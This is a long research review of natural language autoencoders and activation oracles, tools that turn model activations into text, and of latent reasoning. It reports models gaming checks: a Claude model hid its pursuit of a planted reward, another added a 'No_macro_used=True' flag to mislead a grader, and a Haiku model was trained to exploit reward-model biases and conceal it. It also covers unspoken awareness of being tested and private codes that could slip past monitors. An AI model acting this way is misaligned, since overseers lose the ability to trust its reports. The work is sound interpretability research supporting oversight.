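2. The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with h in place of one token's embedding, and writes a text z of four or five fragments.
3. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the chosen layer. It reads z and nothing else. A learned linear adjustment then turns its activation at the last token into a guess ĥ.

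The training tries to make the guess as close as possible to the original:

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

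The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because the correct vector is known for every text it reads. The verbalizer is harder to train because it picks discrete words. "Rabbit" can't be changed gradually into "mouse", so the error can't be backpropagated through the text to show how each word should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each description. If three descriptions led to errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, training would make the second more probable and the first less probable. Both models learn from the same batch of descriptions, so the reconstructor adapts to the verbalizer's style as the verbalizer learns which descriptions the reconstructor can use.

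### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require z to be English, so two networks this powerful could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

The main protection is a warm start. Before the reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the next stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it has learned. In simplified form, it maximises

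−‖h − ĥ‖² − β D_KL(AV ‖ AV₀)

where AV stands for the verbalizer's word probabilities, AV₀ for its probabilities just after the warm start, and β for the strength of the penalty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their fragments and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also have relied on copying the text that the target model had read. It does quote some sentences, but its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy many of the training texts in full. The writing still gets steadily worse during training because nothing rewards good prose.

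A drawback of the warm start, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, is that their instructions "deliberately" lead Opus 4.5 toward certain kinds of answers. Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be thinking at a given point in a text without seeing any activations, and the verbalizer learned from those guesses what a description of a thought should look like. Later training can correct the guesses only where a correction helps to rebuild the vector.

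The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, each at a single layer about two thirds of the way up the model. Their descriptions also became more informative on five tests where researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test.

### One activation, there and back

In the planned rhyme example, Opus 4.6 receives the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and has to write the second. The researchers take the activation at the line break, before the model has written anything.

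The verbalizer describes this vector in five fragments, which mention a humorous verse, a children's poetry format and a punchline about a rabbit. They also include invented quotations that are not in the prompt. The reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Without intervention, Opus 4.6 finishes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A good reader of verse could have guessed the rabbit from the carrot and "grab it", so the description alone is weak evidence of a plan. Editing the description gives stronger evidence. Besides changing "rabbit" to "mouse", the researchers changed "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then added the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two versions, Δ, to the real activation:

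h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines stopped making sense, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

Replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. It consistently changed the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which earlier research had located the plan. The description of Opus 4.6's activation may therefore have been right about the rhyme, but that activation may have been only one of several places that held the plan.

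The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt tells Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asks for a random odd number. The model usually gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a single token in the system prompt and added the resulting difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. No number appeared in the edit, so it must have affected something that the choice of number depends on. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have reacted as it would to a new instruction in its prompt, in which case the result would not show that the original state was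 a belief. The researchers also could not reproduce the effect through the public version of the model.

### Leads that researchers could check

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions referred to the language of the answer well before the model used it, and rarely referred to any other. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This is good evidence that the descriptions were informative, because they led to a specific prediction about something outside the model.

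A second case is closer to the egg problem. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

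Anthropic had less evidence to check the descriptions against when Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions portrayed this as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task. The variable does look like one, but there is no separate record of the model's intention.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The same problem affects the best-known results. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic wants to know how often models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports that descriptions of Claude's activations indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of whether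 Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced any suspicion in that test. It was under 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them.

To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A separate model graded the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of a sample of 186. A response counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

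This rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the 50 descriptions were independent and each had a 0.6 per cent chance of mentioning a test, the rule would flag 26 per cent of responses. The comparison with real conversations is therefore more informative than the 26 per cent itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss many cases. In a test where Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it.

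Two further experiments changed how strongly the model should suspect a test. In the first, the researchers added or subtracted a vector that represents being tested, and the NLA's measure rose or fell accordingly in all six tests they tried. In the second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For example, an exam-style chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

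These results show that the descriptions track something that separates tests from real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld argue that a vector recording only that a prompt looks artificial, or has the format of a benchmark, would have responded to all these changes in the same way. The grading adds to this doubt, because one excerpt that counted as aware only called the text consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model could recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding anything about its own situation.

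### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether an NLA helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. For this test, researchers planted a motive in a version of Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

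The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that attributed the habit to known reward model biases.

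That is a clear improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA helped them connect the odd habits to their cause, but not find significantly more of the habits. It also had to be trained on the right layer, because an NLA trained on a higher layer mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented study almost immediately and the NLA gave no benefit.

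The verbalizer may also have relied on information already in its weights. It began as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so those weights encoded information about the Oxford study before it processed any activations. Some of its descriptions named the study. The lead would be useful to an auditor whatever its source, but it isn't certain that the verbalizer got it from the activation it was describing.

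### Reusing a translator on a fine-tuned model

Developers keep adjusting their models, and training a new NLA for every version would be expensive. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (October 2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA trained on the original model still works on a modified one. They used Anthropic's public NLAs for four open models and 20 fine-tuned copies of each model, all trained to play a game in which the model conceals a secret word. The table shows the average change in FVE when the NLA reads these copies instead of the original.

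| Model | Prompts about the game | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Three of the four NLAs carried over with little or no loss. The one for Llama lost a lot on prompts about the game, where fine-tuning had also moved the activations furthest. But it had started from a higher FVE, and even after this loss it rebuilt vectors about as well as the Qwen NLA did on its original model. The Qwen NLA was unusable on a more heavily retrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. These results measure how well the NLAs rebuild vectors, which is easier to check than whether their descriptions remain true.

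Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the NLAs to find out what fine-tuning had changed. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same token and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the model didn't have to write anything. They then trained the verbalizer further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the word. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B that it had not seen in training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

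The NLA did less well at identifying broader misbehaviour. Three models had become generally misaligned after training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and an AI judge graded audits of them from 1 to 5. Audits using the NLA averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for a method that combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. Because of its training, the NLA tended to start its descriptions with the genre and format of a text, and the judge often took this for the main finding.

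### Cost and production monitoring

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Describing a sample of 50 tokens takes only 25,000, but may miss the important ones. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sparse autoencoders and probes need much less compute to run, so they are more practical for monitoring a model throughout its training.

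In May, Anthropic considered NLAs too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training. It said that it read their descriptions for general themes, which it tried to confirm by other methods. By December, according to Lindsey, the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. These monitors presumably read only selected activations or use something that needs less computation than the original NLA. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They are increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

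### Models that feed their vectors back

No one appears to have published a test of an activation oracle or an NLA on a model that feeds its vectors back as input, though an obscure one may exist. The open models in the experiments above are ordinary transformers, and Anthropic has given no sign that its Claude models are anything else. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) comes fairly close, describing a model that answers questions about images and, much like Coconut, uses its final hidden state as the next input. Its training includes a loss that relates those vectors to a written chain of thought. But this method trains the reasoning model to be explainable, whereas a verbalizer has to read a model without changing it.

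The reconstruction loss would work unchanged on continuous thoughts, since it needs only vectors. The warm start would be harder because Opus 4.5 summarises the text up to the token whose activation is being described. In a run of six continuous thoughts, the text stops at the question, so all six would get the same summary. Researchers could use the steps of a written solution instead, but Bai and colleagues' multiplication network shows that a model trained on such steps may learn to calculate differently.

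Model size is another obstacle. A verbalizer normally starts as a copy of its target, and many experiments with continuous thoughts use GPT-2, which would struggle to write useful descriptions. A stronger model could write them, but it would have to learn to interpret GPT-2's vectors from scratch. Its mistakes would also be harder to catch, because there is no text between one continuous thought and the next. When an NLA describes an ordinary model, researchers can check many of its claims against the text that the model was reading or writing.

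## How can a fluent description be wrong?

A description of an activation can be wrong about the text the model was reading or about what the model did with that text. Researchers can measure errors about the text because they have it. Errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, and a false description can pass several tests that seem to rule out such errors.

### Invented details

Verbalizers often confabulate, meaning they make claims that sound right but that the activation doesn't support. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA's description mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never cites.

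To find out how common false claims are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were plausible much more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 per cent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people, places or other entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. Most of the false claims, like the Korean source, were at least related to the text.

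Training an NLA to rebuild activations better doesn't seem to make its descriptions more accurate. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs improved at reconstruction. In an NLA that *How robust* trained for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training, while the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, but a far larger share of its claims were plausible. The figures for the two NLAs aren't strictly comparable, because the models and graders differed.

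If a description of the egg problem mentions four boxes, anyone can see from the question that there were three. But there may be no text against which to check a claim that the model subtracted the broken eggs before multiplying. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to report the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims about reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, though they admit that nobody knows whether a verbalizer confabulates equally often in both kinds of claim.

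### Text inversion

Suppose a verbalizer receives a vector from a model that is computing 17 × 24. It might recover the problem from the vector, compute 17 × 20 = 340 itself, and report 340 as the model's intermediate result. It would give the same report even if the model had worked digit by digit and never used 340, because the verbalizer would be describing its own solution.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call the recovery of nearby text from an activation "text inversion". They tested the public activation oracles for Qwen3, which were trained to do this. About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples asked for words just before or after a given position. An oracle that reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic may therefore only have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" from the previous sentence.

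Researchers can separate the two by keeping the words fixed and changing the information the model is given. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, such as one that gives a swimming pool's length and width and another that gives only its floor area. They then found neutral phrases that the model wrote in response to both, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked it whether the problem lacked information. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. The oracle probably relied on the words, although the activations at these phrases might also have contained little about the missing dimensions. A probe trained on the same activations could help to show whether they did.

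In another experiment, the researchers changed the reasoning before a fixed phrase. A model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391 and was about to reconsider. The researchers rewrote the working to check the last digit instead, then gave the oracle only the activations for the tokens ". Wait,", which appeared in both versions. The oracle's answer changed correctly from identities to digits, but the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited solutions, every correct change repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle read.

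A simpler control gives another language model the text without the activations. The oracle explained about 2,300 places where Qwen3-32B changed course during arithmetic problems, and roughly 10 per cent of its explanations were correct and specific. Excluding the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5 per cent.

The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, also reports that an oracle may answer from its own knowledge, because it is itself a capable language model. When the researchers asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China, it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it knew the same facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship.

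However, some successes do not come from the text. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while another language model still rated its writing as normal. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, fine-tuning copies of four models to each conceal one of three words, "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then read the copies with the NLAs for the original models. None of the prompts contained the words. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions in the prompt, and a word belonging to another copy at no more than 2.8 per cent. The verbalizers were not trained on the fine-tuned copies, so neither the text nor what they learned in training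 can explain the difference.

This shows that a description can contain information from the activation that the text lacks, but a secret word is much simpler than a chain of reasoning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested something closer to reasoning, whether a misleading hint caused a model's mistake. They showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading hint and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. A judge then had to predict the result from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods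 for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Perhaps a single activation contains little about what the model would have done otherwise.

Better training data can reduce text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends training on text that the target model wrote and on questions that an oracle can't answer just by recovering nearby words. These changes modestly reduced vagueness and hallucination in the oracle's answers.

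### Reconstruction and explanation

NLAs receive no question that could suggest an answer, and their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it considers an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that meeting this standard establishes only which activation a description refers to.

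Their example is a description with two parts. The first links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second interprets it as the model deciding to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. In that case, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class barely changes the score. Even a second part that improved the score could be false. Changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour could distinguish the true account from the false one, because they predict different effects.

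A private code makes the problem clearer. Suppose an NLA rebuilds every activation perfectly, and its descriptions of multiplications are all true. Let σ be a rule that swaps the numbers 340 and 350 wherever they appear in a text. We can build a second NLA that applies the swap after writing a description and reverses it before rebuilding the vector:

AV′(h) = σ(AV(h)), AR′(z) = AR(σ⁻¹(z))

AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)) = h

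Here AV and AR are the original verbalizer and reconstructor. The second NLA also rebuilds every activation perfectly, but whenever the activation encodes 340, the description contains 350. The text is still fluent English. Paraphrasing it or translating it into French would leave the wrong number in place, so the tests Anthropic used to look for hidden codes could miss this one. Both NLAs get the same reconstruction score, and the same is true for any swap that the reconstructor can reverse.

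Dingeto found such codes in small experiments where the correct description was always known. Each text was a story or a marketplace scene made by filling the blanks in a template. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. One code used a blank that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained the answer. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected it, so replacing the reconstructor is a good test for private codes.

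An ordinary NLA may have a different problem: its verbalizer can invent specific facts with almost no effect on the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The share of claims that reflect the activation is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. The reconstruction stayed good when the descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when their main content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the gist. Many of the specific facts were apparently not in the activation.

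*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing whether an outside reader can use a description to pick the right target from several candidates. This avoids rewarding a private code that only the original pair of models can decode. But the test can miss confabulations, because a description that contains false claims can still pass if its true claims distinguish the target from the other candidates.

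Useful content can also disappear as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems immediately and checked whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as using Vieta's formulas. Such mentions became more frequent during the first 100 training steps and then less frequent, even though reconstruction kept improving. Describing the method may take up space that the verbalizer could use for content that helps reconstruction more.

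### The case for NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Their case for trusting NLAs rests partly on the warm start and the penalty that keep the text close to ordinary English, on checks by independent methods, and on reading for repeated themes.

The warm start makes a large private code less likely, because the verbalizer begins by using words in their usual meanings and there is little reason for that to change. Training also removes some errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example in the warm start. The sentence vanished from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it used up part of a 150-token limit without helping with reconstruction.

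False statements that vary with the text, however, can survive training. In the same study, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the warm start, such as a claim that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training had removed content that was useless for reconstruction, but much of the false content remained. The descriptions usually still quoted the last token correctly, which may explain part of the score. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph, which describes that token, reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model, but it suggests that the truth of an NLA's claims depends heavily on the guesses used for its warm start.

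Independent checks are a better defence. Anthropic found the faulty training data that its NLA had pointed to, and an attribution graph supported the account of the rigged calculator. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing in the cases that matter most, because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because researchers can still do what Šekrst and Geld themselves propose, which is to change the activation and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. But it is hard to find a prediction that follows from a belief and not also from something simpler, such as recognising a benchmark's format.

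Some evidence also supports looking for repeated themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier positions. Deleting true claims also usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this effect was too noisy to verify a single claim. Both results cover only claims about the text, and a consistent bias would also produce repeated claims. Jakkli and colleagues asked an activation oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, and it kept giving 10 and 12, including for a problem whose answer was −8,369. Neighbouring activations also share most of their context, so ten similar descriptions are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

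### Training a describer to please

To reduce confabulation, Bazzani and Mossing added a language model as a judge, which rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid penalties by writing "an award ceremony" instead of naming the award, the date and the host, which makes the description more accurate but less useful.

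They got better results by running 500 steps without the judge and then 50 with it. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. However, the NLA became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. This is worrying because a reader can't find an injected concept in the text. A judge that checks claims against the text rewards a verbalizer for describing the text, but not for making accurate claims about hidden reasoning.

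Vagueness is a problem even without such a judge. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49 per cent of an activation oracle's answers about reasoning problems were vague or generic. Some of these answers would look correct to a lenient reader whatever the model was doing.

Rewards based on reconstruction can go wrong in a similar way. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstructor depended on. The score rose, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that fine-tuning can also make an oracle fail to report a particular concept. A probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's later layers restored the correct answer. The oracle usually gave its wrong answers with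 confidence, so a reader would have had no warning that they were wrong.

### AVPO: recover the text first

A method from September 2026 separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, call it AVPO, for activation verbalization through preference optimization. Suppose a model has read that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards in March 2002. An ordinary oracle might name the wrong host, and nobody could tell whether it failed to find the name in the activation or lost it while composing the answer. AVPO produces an intermediate text that people can inspect:

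1. An inverter receives the activation at the last token of a passage and tries to write out the whole passage. It doesn't see any question.
2. A separate, frozen language model answers questions using only that reconstructed text. It sees neither the activation nor the original passage.

The inverter first learns from passages of up to 64 tokens paired with their activations. This training treats every word as equally important, so a second stage teaches it which reconstructions are better. It writes eight versions of each passage, and each receives a score

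R = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

where G measures whether the text supports correct answers about the gist, D does the same for details, and A measures how well its names and numbers match the original. The weights λ add up to 1. Training then makes the inverter more likely to produce a high-scoring version than a low-scoring one, and researchers can repeat the process for several rounds.

The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. UAV is the best earlier method in the comparison, which did not include NLAs. The last column gives the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

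| Method | Gist score (%) | Detail score (%) | Repetitive texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 45.4 | 53.1 | – |
| AVPO, first stage only | 41.5 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| AVPO, four rounds of preferences | 59.3 | 62.4 | 28.4 |
| The same, with the smaller Qwen3-4B as inverter | 62.5 | 62.3 | 36.6 |

The best AVPO versions beat UAV by 17.1 points on gist and 9.3 on details. Almost all of the improvement came from training on comparisons between versions, since training on the preferred versions alone helped very little. But the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the question-based rewards during training and the scores afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore reflect that model's scoring biases, and the rise in repetition suggests that the inverter had learned some undesirable patterns that raised its scores. In tests on unfamiliar material, scored by a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, AVPO recovered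 the intent of harmful requests better than the earlier methods and invented patients' names far less often in clinical summaries.

These are real gains in reading what an activation preserves about a passage, but AVPO is designed to invert text, and its training rewards only recovering the passage. Given a vector from a model computing 17 × 24, a perfect inverter would return "17 × 24". If someone then asked for the intermediate steps, the frozen model might work them out itself and answer 340 and 68. It would give the same answer if the target model had worked digit by digit, or had made a mistake and was about to write 398. A perfect inverter also couldn't distinguish the copies that concealed "moon", "ship" and "snow", because all three had read the same prompt.

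AVPO could still be useful as a control for other verbalizers. If an NLA reports that a model is representing the number 340, researchers could test what the frozen model infers from AVPO's reconstruction. If it also infers 340, the NLA may have only solved the problem itself, and only an intervention on the activation could show whether the target model used that number.

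## What has been found inside models that feed their vectors back?

Researchers have run such interventions on several models that feed their vectors back, and have read the vectors with lenses and probes. On school arithmetic, the vectors often contain intermediate results that people can read and the model later uses. On logic puzzles, the models usually give the same answers without their vectors. This is a problem for the boldest claim about continuous thoughts, that one vector can hold many lines of reasoning at once, because these puzzles inspired it.

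### Many paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues suspected that Coconut's vectors represented several options at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved that continuous thoughts can do this in principle. Their task uses a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The model is given a starting point and two other points, and must say which of the two can be reached from the start by following the arrows. ProsQA is the same task in words, with rules such as "every wumpus is a tumpus" in place of arrows.

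Zhu and colleagues showed that a transformer with only two layers can solve any such problem, up to a size limit, with D continuous thoughts. D is the graph's diameter, the most arrows needed to get from one point to another by the shortest route. For a transformer of fixed depth that writes its reasoning, the best known method takes O(n²) steps, where n is the number of points. A graph with 100 points and a diameter of 5 would therefore take five continuous thoughts, or written steps on the order of 100² = 10,000. However, nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

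In their construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every point v in V_c

where V_c is the set of points within c arrows of the start, |V_c| is the size of that set, and u_v is the embedding of point v. Take a graph in which arrows lead from r to a and b, from a to c, and from b to d. After one step from r, the vector is (u_r + u_a + u_b)/√3. After two steps it contains all five points, each with a weight of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

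The first layer copies the embeddings of each arrow's two ends onto the token that marks the arrow. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every arrow that starts from a point it already contains, and adds the points those arrows lead to. The network then removes weak entries and evens out the weights. It answers by comparing the final vector with the two candidates. Here d would score 0.45 and an unreachable point would score 0.

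A vector like this would be easy to translate. The proof assumes that the embeddings are all at right angles to one another, so a lens that compared the vector with each embedding would list exactly the points the search had reached. The translation would be a list of possibilities instead of a single step.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning, a two-layer model solved about 75 per cent and a twelve-layer model 83 per cent, while guessing would solve 50 per cent. At the first step, arrows from a point already reached received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step these scores were closer, at 0.29 and 0.12, but arrows on the correct route scored 2.23. The model therefore seems to have searched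 several branches while giving the most attention to the right one.

The model's training solutions had shown only one route per puzzle, so it is surprising that its vectors gave any weight to the other branches. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. During training, the quantity that controls how strongly the two-layer model follows any one local connection stays within a limit, so the model never commits entirely to one branch.

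### Do larger networks search this way?

The evidence for parallel search is much weaker in models with more layers. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six vectors. They ended the latent reasoning early to see whether the answer changed. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any of the vectors to reach their usual answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps.

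They also trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the puzzles, Coconut did just as well when it answered immediately as when it used its vectors, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. This supports the view that the staged training, not the vectors, made Coconut good at ProsQA.

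Aswal and colleagues reached a similar result by removing the vectors from trained GPT-2 models. Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, and CODI's stayed at 80.0 per cent. Yet Coconut still showed the pattern that had suggested a search, in which probability moves from one vector to the next towards the points that lead to the target. The version with pause tokens, which feeds nothing back, showed the same pattern. When they mixed up Coconut's training stages, the pattern reversed, although this model still fed its vectors back and scored 96.0 per cent.

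None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about what a transformer could do. The two-layer experiment's result may also still be correct. A two-layer network probably cannot follow four arrows in one pass, so the vectors would help it, whereas GPT-2's twelve layers may be enough to find the route while reading the question. If so, larger models may start to search in their vectors only when a problem is too long for a single pass, and ProsQA's problems are too short to show this.

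The vectors on these puzzles can influence the model's answers even though the model doesn't need the vectors to solve the puzzles. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each vector to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions left accuracy intact, but amplifying them many times over changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. An accurate translation of such a vector might therefore still give a false account of how the model solved the puzzle.

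### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Arithmetic gives clearer results because the models do need their vectors. Researchers tested a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 problems with a fixed structure. In one, a team of 3 gains 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The written solution would be 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. With the logit lens, the researchers read "8" from the third of the six vectors and "16" from the fifth. The final answer, 24, did not appear, presumably because CODI's training solutions leave out the last step.

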